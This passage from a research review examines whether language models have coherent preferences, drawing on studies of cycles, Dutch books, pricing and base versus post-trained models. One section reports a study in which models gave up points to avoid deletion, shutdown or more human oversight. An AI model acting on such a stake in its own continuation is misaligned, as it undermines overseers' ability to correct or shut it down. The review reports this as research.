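| Study | What has to go right | Result | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | One triple contains no cycle | About 97.5% for GPT-4o | 75% |
| Buchanan and Foster | The third choice agrees with the first two | 95.7–100% for 11 of 12 models | 50% |
| Wasson and colleagues | None of 35 triples contains a cycle | 60% of sets | 0.24% |
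| Ajayi and colleagues | Seven win rates never fall | 59.5% of curves | About 0.2% |

A set of seven moral principles contains 35 triples. If each triple had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of being a cycle, only about 59 per cent of sets would be free of cycles, close to what Wasson and colleagues found. So a 60 per cent pass rate could be compatible with a very low cycle rate. But cycles can also cluster in particular models. Llama 4's averaged choices contained cycles in 11 of the 35 triples, slightly more than we would expect from coin tosses. The moral test's results therefore seem to reflect large differences between models as well as a stricter rule.

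How consistent a model's preferences are also depends on the options. The portfolios differ only in return and risk, so a model only has to weigh the two in roughly the same way each time. Cruelty to animals and disloyalty have no such common scale, and neither do happiness and alligators. An earlier study, *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025), used choice experiments designed for people and found that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 generally satisfied transitivity, so violations aren't inevitable even in older models.

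The by-product explanation fits this pattern well. Finance writing contains many comparisons of risk and return, but few people have written about whether ten minutes of intense happiness is worth more than an alligator's life. The outcome-driven explanation can also account for the difference between portfolios and moral scenes, because training on problems with checkable answers gives models practice at combining numbers.

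The learned-norm explanation is harder to assess because the models mostly answered each question without access to their other answers, so a model that would correct a contradiction usually had no chance to do so. However, the effects of presentation order count against a strong implicit habit of consistency, because such a habit should have kept a model's judgment the same when two scenes swapped places.

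## Bets, prices and actions: does coherence carry over when it matters?

The choices in these surveys had no consequences for the models. If the outcome-driven explanation is right, models should be most coherent where incoherence loses money, such as when they set odds, quote prices or decide whether to take a job. Researchers have tested models in all three situations, mostly with imaginary money.

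### Betting against a model's forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured the guaranteed profit a bettor could make from a model's forecasts. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, and asked for the probability of each event in a separate conversation.

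In one unusually incoherent case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 to a rise of less than one, and 0.8167 to a return anywhere in those two ranges. The first two numbers add up to only 0.7833. A bettor could buy a ticket on each narrow range from the model for 78.33 cents in total and sell it a ticket on the combined range for 81.67 cents. If each winning ticket pays $1, the payouts cancel out whatever the stock does, and the bettor keeps 3.34 cents, or about 1.1 cents for each dollar staked.

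Fourteen forecasts allow many such combinations. To find the best one, Andrews and Sarkar used a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. Let bᵢ be the stake on event i, with a negative number for a bet against it. The program finds

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

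The part in square brackets is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome. The program chooses the bets that maximize this profit without staking more than $1 in total. The maximum profit is zero exactly when the forecasts are coherent, and it measures how far they are from being coherent. In the example, raising each of the two narrow forecasts by about 1.1 percentage points and lowering the broad one by the same amount is enough to make them coherent.

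GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with an average guaranteed profit against it of about 0.2 cents per dollar staked. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, at about 20 cents. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91), although accuracy varied far less. A forecaster who gave every event its correct probability would automatically be coherent, so these results don't show that the models learned coherence as a norm.

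In further experiments, Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times. It gave the same answer every time to 95 per cent of the questions, so random variation explains little of its incoherence. Irrelevant details had a much larger effect, and could raise the guaranteed profit tenfold. The most harmful details were a note that the person asking felt optimistic and a note that their gut feeling was "around 70%". Even a remark about having had coffee that morning made the forecasts less coherent. The 70 per cent note may work by pulling every forecast towards the same number. If a model moves its forecasts for "the stock will rise" and "the stock will not rise" both towards 70 per cent, the two probabilities will add up to more than 1.

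But when the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) found a similar difference with questions about future events, such as whether a Spider-Man film would score at least 95 per cent on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. They tested three rules of probability, one of which is that a score of at least 95 can't be more likely than a score of at least 90. When they asked related questions in separate conversations, they could construct a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in one conversation, they could do so in 10 per cent of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These rates don't measure how much a bettor would win, but they suggest that the models have learned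 the rules and can apply them when the related answers are in the same conversation.

According to Andrews (2026), *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, 2025) found that a trader can use either method to extract value from language models. A further question is whether a model would keep accepting such trades once it could see its earlier ones.

### Two ways to ask for a price

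Preferences can be transitive and still produce inconsistent prices, because transitivity concerns only the order of the options. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested whether a model's prices are consistent with each other. They described a user's tastes to a model and asked for the most that user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. Separately, they showed the model two options with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

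Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $150 for a 2.8-star hotel room and $400 for a five-star room. If the rooms cost $100 and $550, the first is worth $50 more than its price and the second $150 less, so the five-star room would have to become $200 cheaper before the user was indifferent. If the model directly estimates this price cut at $120, the two methods differ by $80, or about a quarter of the average listed price. If it directly estimates that the five-star room could cost $50 more, the two methods lead to different choices of room.

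Ford and colleagues tested six models and asked each question 15 times. The results of the two methods differed by more than chance would explain in 42 to 88 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model, but clearly favoured opposite options in only 2 to 12.5 per cent. The models were therefore much more consistent about which option was better than about how much better it was.

The researchers also looked for the single set of values that best fitted each model's answers. The typical error was 2 to 6 per cent of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 19 to 45 per cent for hotels. The designs differed too much for a strict comparison, but the hotel questions included offers such as a half-star room for $1,000 a night. Few people have written about whether to accept such an offer, so under the by-product explanation we would expect less consistent answers there.

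Ford and colleagues ran a test that more closely resembles a money pump. They compared a model's price for one large change, such as a much bigger apartment, with the sum of its prices for smaller changes that add up to it. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap grew from 8 per cent of the listed price with two steps to 36 per cent with 16. If a model traded at these prices, someone could profit by trading with it in small steps one way and in a single large step back. However, the test covered only four sequences of changes.

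These results assume that each dollar matters equally to the user, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget. Ford and colleagues also point out that people's stated prices depend on how researchers ask for them. We can't tell whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for without people's answers to the same questions. The models were also estimating someone else's preferences, and might give more consistent prices if asked for their own.

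### Do models act on their stated values?

Mahajan and colleagues compared the values models stated in answer to abstract questions with their decisions in moral dilemmas. The answer options affected both the size of the gap between the two and whether the gap shrank as models improved. When models had to choose a side in both settings, capability had no clear relationship to how well their decisions matched their stated values. When models could answer the abstract questions neutrally but had to choose in the dilemmas, the decisions of more capable models matched their stated values more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models.

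Mahajan and colleagues also tried to make each model's choices match its own ranking of 16 values by putting that ranking in its instructions before the dilemmas. A few small models improved modestly, but many followed their stated ranking less closely than before, and the Claude models consistently got worse. This counts somewhat against the learned-norm explanation, since a model that treats consistency as a standard should follow its stated values more closely when they are in its instructions. The result isn't decisive, because a general ranking doesn't settle every case. Someone who ranks privacy above creativity might reasonably give up a little privacy for a great work of art.

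A simpler test is to change the size of the stakes and see whether the model's choices follow. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, had eight models play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and earned that many points. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brought something the model might want to avoid:

- a reduction in its computing power
- restrictions on its capabilities
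- more human oversight
- shutdown
- deletion

In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time. The researchers varied the intensity of each consequence from 0 to 10 and ran every prompt 50 times at each level. A model that cared about both points and survival might take the three points when the threat of deletion was low and give them up when it was high.

In 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario, choices changed with the stakes by more than chance would explain. Only five met the researchers' standard for meaningful coherence, which also required a fairly large change in a consistent direction. Another 17 showed weak trade-offs and 26 showed none. *Beyond Mimicry* describes large differences even within one model family. Claude Opus 4.1 gave up points at almost any risk of deletion but ignored most other threats, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up points only when the risk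 of deletion reached about the middle of the scale.

A model that makes no trade-offs may still have consistent preferences. The prompt set the goal of maximizing points, so a model that always picked 3 was following its instructions. Irregular choices, such as avoiding a mild threat but accepting a more severe one, are better evidence of incoherence. Mikaelson and colleagues found unstable patterns in 45.8 per cent of combinations. But chance variation among 50 answers at each of 11 levels can easily interrupt a steady trend, so some of these patterns may be noise.

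The researchers considered whether models avoided deletion only because a deleted player can't earn more points. If so, the aversion should have disappeared when they told the models that this was the final round. It didn't, which counts against that explanation. But the game had no real consequences for the models, and they may have treated the threats as part of a story.

### Decisions based on a model's own odds

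Models look much more coherent when they state a probability and act on it in the same reply. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts, one after another. A model earned $1 for code that worked and lost $1 for code that didn't. Before each contract, it estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. At a 60 per cent chance of success, the expected profit is 0.6 × $1 − 0.4 × $1 = $0.20, so an agent that cared only about expected profit would accept. It would decline any contract with less than a 50 per cent chance.

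The models' decisions closely followed their stated odds. For each model, the researchers looked for a threshold in those odds that separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and let it change with the model's profits so far. These thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. But every model was overconfident. The researchers had chosen the tasks so that the models could complete only half of them, so a model that gave itself an 80 per cent chance on each contract would expect to earn 60 cents per contract but would earn nothing on average. Some models, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, became more selective after failures and earned more.

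Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions are consistent with maximizing expected utility. Part of this conclusion follows automatically from their method. At its threshold p, an agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so if u(w) is the utility of having w dollars,

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w).

Suppose the threshold is 0.6 when the model has no money. Setting u(0) to 0 and u(1) to 1 gives u(−1) = −1.5, so losing a dollar matters one and a half times as much as gaining one. The researchers repeated this calculation for each level of profit and found that utility always rose with money, as it should for a rational agent. But the calculated utility had to rise, because the equation makes each extra dollar add (1 − p)/p times as much utility as the dollar before it, and that ratio is positive for any threshold p between 0 and 1.

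The evidence for rationality is therefore how well the thresholds fit, but a good fit can be easy to achieve. A low threshold will fit any model that accepts nearly every contract. The instructions also told models to decline contracts if they weren't confident, and each model wrote its odds immediately before its decision, which both make a good fit more likely.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave four model configurations information about patients and asked how likely each patient was to have a condition. In separate conversations, they asked each configuration to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The best choice depends on the penalty for each kind of mistake and for deferring. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed diagnosis and 0.5 for deferring. A doctor who wants to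 minimize the expected penalty should diagnose the condition if its probability is above 50 per cent, rule it out below 12.5 per cent, and defer in between.

The researchers inferred the costs that best explained each model's probabilities and decisions. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table shows how often each set of costs predicted the model's decision.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt included the model's own probability |
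|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The models described their own priorities poorly, but their decisions were fairly coherent, and more so when they could see the probability they had given earlier. Some scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because in some settings the models deferred on almost every patient, and a very low penalty for deferring would be enough to explain that.

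Including the probability also changed the priorities implied by the models' decisions. The models deferred less often, as though the penalty for deferring had increased. Yamin and colleagues tested whether the penalties implied by a model's original decisions could predict how much it would benefit from seeing the true probabilities. The predictions failed, with a correlation of −0.26 between predicted and actual improvement. When the researchers let the penalties change along with the probabilities, the correlation rose to 0.75. A model's decisions could therefore be quite consistent within each type of prompt but reflect different objectives across types.

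### Is it the cost or the attention?

The contents of a model's context seem to explain these results better than the stakes do. Models often contradicted themselves when related questions came in separate conversations, and did so much less when their earlier answers were in context. Andrews also describes tests in which models widely violated axioms of rational choice but did much better when they used more tokens for reasoning. The extra reasoning would have given them more opportunity to detect a conflict.

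The failures are evidence against a general drive to avoid exploitation. An agent with such a drive should give odds that are safe even against a bettor who spreads the questions over many conversations, and a remark about coffee shouldn't make it easier to exploit. But a model that learned a norm of consistency from text, and applied it only when it noticed a conflict, would fail in the same cases. So would a model that learned a habit of coherence from reinforcement learning on long tasks, because that training rewards results within a single task. The evidence against the outcome-driven explanation is also weaker than it appears, because a model may have no reason to protect itself from imaginary losses.

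Raising the stakes wouldn't be enough to separate these possibilities, since a large loss might just make the model pay more attention. A better experiment would keep the stakes the same and change whether incoherence helps or hurts the model. Researchers could give a model a budget of computing time that it needs to finish a programming task, and ask for its probabilities in separate conversations, where they often contradict each other. They could then show it those probabilities in a single conversation, invite it to revise them, and offer it bets at the odds it settled on.

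Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.6 both to rain and to no rain, as in the earlier Dutch book. In one condition, it would have to buy a ticket on each outcome and would certainly lose 0.2 units of computing time. In the other, it would sell the same two tickets and certainly gain 0.2. If the model had learned only to avoid bad outcomes, it should correct its probabilities when buying and leave them alone when selling. If it had learned consistency as a norm, it should correct them in both conditions, even though it would give up a guaranteed gain when selling. If its coherence were only a by-product of agreement in text, the direction of the bets should make no difference, and it would have no particular reason to correct its probabilities in either condition.

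Losses might still attract more attention than gains, so a third group of models should be shown their contradictory probabilities without any bets. If models have learned coherence as a norm, they should correct the probabilities in this group too. It would also help to include a model whose training had certainly put it under pressure from outcomes. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* offers a way to produce one, by training the model against a bettor that learns to exploit it.

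## Comparing training stages and testing what text teaches

The odds and prices in these tests came almost entirely from fully trained assistants, so they can't show which part of training made the answers coherent. Comparing a base model with its post-trained version tests this more directly, as does swapping training data between models. The learned-norm explanation also requires that human text teach models an ideal of rational behaviour, and researchers have looked for signs that it does.

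### One base model and its post-trained version

Ajayi and colleagues included a base model and its post-trained version in their ladder experiment, which checked that improving an option never makes a model less likely to choose it. GLM-4.5 Base passed on 10.1 per cent of its curves, compared with 79.5 per cent for the post-trained version answering without reasoning.

The base model's answers were still systematic, with a reliable upward trend in 87.4 per cent of curves, compared with 79.1 per cent after post-training. Knowing the step on the ladder helped predict held-back choices for 99 per cent of ladders before post-training and 98 per cent after it. The paper's appendix at one point describes the base model's trend as running the wrong way, but this seems to be a mistake, because the trend test counts only rising trends.

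Part of the gap between 10.1 and 79.5 per cent may come from the scoring. The post-trained model named a letter, at a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time. For the base model, the researchers used log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers. They don't explain how they turned these into win rates. Suppose they used the probabilities themselves, and that the model chose the ladder option with these probabilities on the seven steps:

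52%, 55%, 54%, 58%, 61%, 60%, 64%.

This curve falls twice, so it fails. A second model could have exactly the same probabilities but always name the more probable option. It would choose the ladder option on every step, so its win rate would stay at 100 per cent. It would pass because it is more decisive than the first model, even though its underlying preferences are no more coherent.

The base model's dips seem to have been small. On average, a curve that only rises or only falls accounts for 96 per cent of the variation in its win rates. The pass rates also exaggerate the difference between the models at each step. If the six steps up a ladder were independent, the chance of no fall at each step would be about 68 per cent for the base model and 96 per cent for the post-trained one.

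Other evidence links decisiveness to post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models can describe a spread of answers but fail to reproduce it when they give each answer in a separate call, and it traces the failure to post-training for following instructions. This fits the by-product explanation, which predicts that a base model already ranks options roughly by value and that post-training makes its answers firmer. The result also fits the learned-norm explanation if post-training made a careful speaker the model's default character.

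Comparing one model before and after post-training can't settle this, because it doesn't separate the steps of post-training. Reasoning mode also lowered the post-trained GLM-4.5's pass rate from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent, although it raised the rate for all three sizes of GPT-5.4. If GLM-4.5 had learned consistency as a standard, we would expect extra thinking to raise its pass rate.

### Value rankings in short and long answers

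Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, compared base and post-trained versions of five small models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They call a model consistent if it gives values the same relative importance in different kinds of answer, which is different from transitivity.

The researchers used 1,360 everyday dilemmas. In one, Emma has to decide whether to make her health status public, which sets honesty and courage against privacy and independence. Each model first picked an action in every dilemma, and the researchers inferred from these choices how much weight it gave to each of 301 values. They then asked the model to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with the values it preferred, and counted a value as important if it tended to appear early.

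The two sets of weights were only weakly correlated, and post-training improved the match modestly. Post-training also made repeated long answers more similar to one another, but it did not reliably improve the match between long answers of different lengths, particularly on public issues such as crime and automation.

These results probably understate how stable the models' values are, because an argument's position is only a rough guide to its importance and another model, GPT-4o, had to decide which values each argument expressed. Some of the improvement may have little to do with values, since post-training teaches models to follow instructions, including an instruction to put the preferred values first.

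Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B were both inconsistent, though only OLMo 7B went through preference tuning. This counts against Nair and Wang's suggestion that Mistral 7B remained inconsistent because its developers used only supervised fine-tuning.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained two base models on each other's data to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. They studied 32 cognitive biases (systematic departures from rational judgment), several of which are forms of incoherence. The framing effect, for example, leads people to prefer a treatment with a 90 per cent survival rate to one with a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the two are the same.

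The researchers fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two datasets, Flan and Tulu-2. Flan contains instructions and answers from more than a thousand language tasks, and Tulu-2 consists of conversations between users and assistants. Because chance affects the result of training, the researchers fine-tuned each model three times on each dataset, with different random seeds. They scored each bias from −1 to 1, with positive scores for the bias that people show and negative scores for its opposite.

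Each finished model then had a list of 32 scores, and the researchers tested whether these lists were more alike among models with the same pretraining or the same fine-tuning data. They used several measures, including the silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and around 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 when models were grouped by pretraining, 0.028 when grouped by fine-tuning data, and 0.014 when grouped at random. A program that sorted the models into two groups without information about their training separated them almost exactly by base model. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

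Pretraining therefore mattered more than fine-tuning data, but a score of 0.104 means the groups still overlapped a good deal. The scores before and after the original fine-tuning also make it less clear that biases come from pretraining.

| Bias | OLMo, base | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, base | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by whether the conclusion is believable | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
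| The same with invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The base models hardly showed these biases. Itzhak and colleagues infer that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency, which fine-tuning brings out. Their evidence is that, for the first two biases in the table, most of the models kept the direction associated with their base model even after training on the other model's data. This fits the ladder results, where a base model's near-even answers partly hid an order of preference. It also fits Mazeika and colleagues' guess that shared pretraining data makes different models' utilities converge.

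However, the experiment can't show that the pretraining text caused the difference, because OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design. The researchers also used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added numbers, which takes less compute but might leave more of the original model intact than full fine-tuning would. Both datasets teach by example rather than by rewarding a model for reaching an outcome, so the experiment has little bearing on the outcome-driven explanation.

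### Do models expect people to be rational?

If text teaches rationality as a norm, models should have learned that people are supposed to be rational. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 9,831 choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. At least 15 people had made each choice. The researchers asked models to predict what a person would choose, then compared the predictions with the option with the higher expected value, or average payout.

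| | Correlation without reasoning | Correlation with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's own choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value. When GPT-4o reasoned first, it predicted that people would follow expected value much more closely than they did. Its own choices also followed expected value closely, with a correlation of 0.90. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, its answers became less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

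Maximizing expected value is a stricter requirement than coherence. Someone who takes a sure $5 over an even chance of $11 gives up 50 cents of expected value, but a cautious person can do this consistently and satisfy every axiom of expected utility. So neither the human figure of 0.48 nor GPT-4o's 0.94 measures how coherent the choices were.

The high correlations may also arise because a model that is given payoffs and probabilities, and has room to reason, multiplies them as in a textbook exercise and reports the result as its prediction. A model with a settled habit of treating people as rational would not need to do the calculation first. The answers given without reasoning partly support this explanation. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4 Turbo's answers without reasoning and found that it seemed to weigh probabilities correctly on some occasions and ignore them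 entirely on others.

Their second experiment is harder to explain this way because it involves no payoffs to multiply. A person chooses one of several bags of candy, and an observer judges how strongly the choice suggests that the person likes a particular candy. Choosing that candy alone over a bag with two others, for example, suggests a stronger liking than choosing it when nothing else is available. When people ranked 47 such choices by the strength of the evidence, their ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with a model of rational inference. GPT-4o's ranking, again with reasoning, had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking.

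When the researchers repeated the test with electric shocks in place of candy, people's judgments moved further from the rational model, and GPT-4o's shifted the same way. Its ranking correlated at 0.87 with people's and at most 0.74 with those of the rational models. GPT-4o seems to have learned how people interpret each other, including where they depart from the rational model.

This is the best support so far for the first half of the learned-norm explanation, which is that people explain one another's actions by assuming they had reasons, and models have picked up this assumption. The second half is that a model also applies the standard to its own answers. But a model could do as people do and expect others to be rational without applying the standard to itself.

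### Does the ideal come from text or from post-training?

Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that editing may be partly responsible. Revisions to books and news articles remove mistakes and bad arguments, so such text shows a model people at their most logical. The researchers also suggest that post-training may matter, because a rater comparing two answers may reward the behaviour people expect, whereas a written demonstration may preserve more of how its author behaves.

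They tested only post-trained models, so their experiment can't separate these possibilities. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predicted more than 10,000 human decisions. In games with several rounds, such as bargaining and negotiation, the base models predicted people better by almost ten to one. The post-trained models did better on one-shot textbook games, on choices between lotteries, and even on the first round of the longer games.

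People behave most like textbook players when a game has no history. After a few rounds they start to retaliate, return favours and adapt to the other player's moves. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training biases models towards normative solutions, which helps them predict people's choices where people follow those solutions and hurts where they don't.

If edited text were the whole cause, the base models should have had the same bias. The comparison suggests that post-training adds to the bias, or at least brings it out. Part of the result might arise because post-trained models concentrate their predictions more on one option, which should make them do well where most people choose the same thing and badly where choices vary. Comparing base and post-trained models after adjusting their predictions to be equally concentrated would help test this.

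### Ideal answers to questions about typical ones

A more basic claim is that models confuse what is common with what is good. In *Exploring Value Biases*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the ideal number, and the first number that came to mind. Over ten answers to each question, the mean was 3.36 hours for the average, 1.85 for the ideal and 3.25 for the first number that came to mind, which was thus shifted slightly from the average toward the ideal. The same kind of shift occurred in 24 of 36 categories, more than chance would predict. Earlier experiments had found a similar tendency in people.

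The result is much weaker than it looks, because many of GPT-4's spontaneous answers were close to 3 regardless of the question. It gave 3.7 as the number of calories in a day and 3.2 as the hours of sleep in a night. Most of the categories are things people ought to do less of, such as swearing or arriving late, and have averages well above 3. A program that always answered "3" would fall on the ideal side of the average in 26 of the 36 categories, compared with 24 for GPT-4.

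A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a list of how many hours 100 people spent on it, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 45. In one version, doctors recommended as much glubbing as possible, and more hours received better grades. In another, fewer hours were better, and a third gave no grades. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in all three versions, but when asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave answers shifted towards the end with better grades.

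GPT-4 could not have learned the value of glubbing from its training text, so it must have learned more generally that approval should affect an answer. This shows that a norm can influence a model's output even when the question doesn't ask what is best, but not that consistency is such a norm. The prompt also stressed the benefits so heavily that they may have acted as a hint. Because GPT-4 is post-trained, raters' approval could also have produced the effect.

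### Larger models have more human preferences and more accurate beliefs

A model that had learned rationality as a general standard should apply it to both preferences and beliefs. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that models don't. They gave 12 models 16 questions that psychologists designed to reveal human biases, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, and collected 100 answers to each.

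One preference question has two parts. In the first, you have received $1,000 and must choose between gaining $500 for certain and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. In the second, you have received $2,000 and must choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both parts offer the same final outcomes, which are $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first part and the gamble in the second.

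Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational if it takes the certain option both times. Taking the gamble both times is equally coherent, but they put it in a third category, for answers they consider neither rational nor typical of people. Few answers overall fell into that category.

The more advanced models answered preference questions more like people, but belief questions less like people and more rationally. Claude 2 mostly gave the typical human answer to one of the six preference questions, and its successor Claude 3 Opus did so for four. Gemini 1.0 Pro mostly gave rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so for all ten.

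Many of these questions are famous, so the larger models may have memorized more of what textbooks say about them. Textbooks typically report that most people prefer the gamble in the second part of the money question, and they also explain the right answer to a probability puzzle. A model that repeated both would produce this pattern.

Two further tests make it unlikely that memory explains all of the results. In one, six of the models forecast new, randomly generated number sequences. The large models' forecasts of the next number were close to rational, while the smaller models expected past values to persist too strongly, as people do. In the other, the models looked at price charts and decided how much to invest in stocks. The visually striking parts of the charts, which also sway human investors, influenced the larger models' decisions more than the smaller models'.

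Bini and colleagues conjecture that human feedback made the models' preferences more human, and that more data and computing power made their beliefs more accurate. The second idea fits Hofweber and colleagues' argument that truth gives an agent a reason to have coherent beliefs. Preferences don't have facts to match in the way beliefs do, so as models predict text better, their preferences will become more like those of the people who wrote it. That favours the by-product explanation, as does the finding that more capable models discounted future money in a more human way.

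Prompting models to think of themselves as rational investors who maximize expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 on beliefs. Prompting them to think of themselves as ordinary retail investors lowered the share on preferences by 3.9 points. The learned-norm explanation predicts shifts in these directions when the persona changes, but the shifts are small.

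More detailed instructions were no better. On three of the preference questions, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce the biases further. Summarizing the mistakes people typically make, then instructing the models to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points compared with the simple instruction and raised the share of typical human answers by about 20. The summary seems to have worked partly as a description of how to answer, although a person who accepted the standard could have used it to check their work.

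Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments. Liu and colleagues ran their candy test in April and May 2024, and Bini and colleagues used models of the same generation, such as GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models predate the widespread use of reinforcement learning to teach reasoning, so the experiments are a weak test of the outcome-driven explanation. Shapira and colleagues' comparison is more recent, but it measures how well models predict people, not whether the models' own choices are coherent.

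### Is coherence lowest where text disagrees?

The by-product explanation also predicts that models will be less coherent on topics that divide writers. Ajayi and colleagues report this pattern. Averaged over the models that answered without reasoning, the share of curves that never fell was 38 per cent for personal freedom and 40 per cent for religion, but 68 per cent for life and species. With reasoning, the figures were 39, 43 and 89 per cent. They argue that the models are reproducing contradictions in their training text, because noise would have affected every topic equally.

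There is very little evidence for this. Of the 100 ladders, one concerns religion, three concern personal freedom and four concern life and species. Each model's religion score comes from 30 curves, but all of them use the same seven sentences, so if two neighbouring sentences are in a doubtful order, that can spoil all 30.

US politics would be a better test, since writers certainly disagree about it and it has 29 ladders, but it was not one of the two weakest topics. Selecting ladders also removed many of the relevant disagreements, because GPT-5.5 had to agree with the intended order of the steps. Any effect of controversy would therefore have to come mainly from comparing the steps with the 30 alternatives.

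Noise would affect some topics more than others, because it changes a choice most easily when two options are close in value. If a model prefers a species so strongly that it chooses every step of the ladder over nearly every alternative, its curves will be flat and will pass, even if its judgments are as noisy as they are on religion. The high score for life and species might therefore reflect lopsided comparisons.

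Nair and Wang's study provides a second piece of evidence. The models' values were more stable across everyday dilemmas than across public issues, where opinion is presumably more divided. But the study used 1,360 dilemmas and only 63 questions about public issues. With so few questions, estimates of how a model weighs as many as 301 values will be noisier, which would lower the measured consistency even if the models were equally stable on both.

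A proper test would measure disagreement directly by asking a large group of people to compare the same pairs of options as the models. Researchers could then check whether models produce more cycles where people are more divided. They would also need to match the topics for how close the options are in value. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether people were divided because they disagreed or because there was no clear difference between the options.

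### The missing training experiment

Of the explanations for what models prefer, the by-product explanation gets the most support from these comparisons. A base model already ranks options in a sensible order, pretraining has more influence than fine-tuning data, and larger models have more human-like preferences. The evidence for a learned norm comes from how models reason about other people and from small effects of prompting. None of the experiments shows that text about consistency makes a model's own preferences more coherent, because none changes only that text.

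Itzhak and colleagues describe the basic design, in which researchers pretrain the same model on different texts and then fine-tune each version identically. They reject it for large models as "costly and unrealistic". It would be more practical with small models and invented goods, much as Sivaprasad and colleagues invented a hobby. Hofweber and colleagues propose synthetic text that varies in consistency. To distinguish a norm of consistency from mere consistency, researchers would also need to vary whether writers object to inconsistency.

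That gives four bodies of text. Writers broadly agree on how the invented goods rank in two of them and disagree in the other two. Within each pair, one text includes exchanges in which people point out contradictions, defend themselves and change their minds, and the other doesn't. If coherence is a by-product, it should depend on whether writers agree, and the exchanges should make little difference. If models learn coherence as a norm, the exchanges should make them more coherent even where writers disagree, and most of all when a model's earlier answers are in its context. The exchanges should be about other subjects so that they don't reveal a ranking of the goods. The texts without them should contain an equal amount of other reasoning, because a model trained without any arguments might be incoherent only from lack of practice.

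Each of the four models could then go through reinforcement learning on long tasks unrelated to the invented goods. A rise in coherence across all four would support the outcome-driven explanation. An easier first step would be to run the preference survey and the ladder test on the published stages of Olmo 3. Any gain in coherence in its RL-Zero variant, which skipped the imitation stage, could not have come from copying a careful assistant.

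## Would a learned norm of rationality survive reflection?

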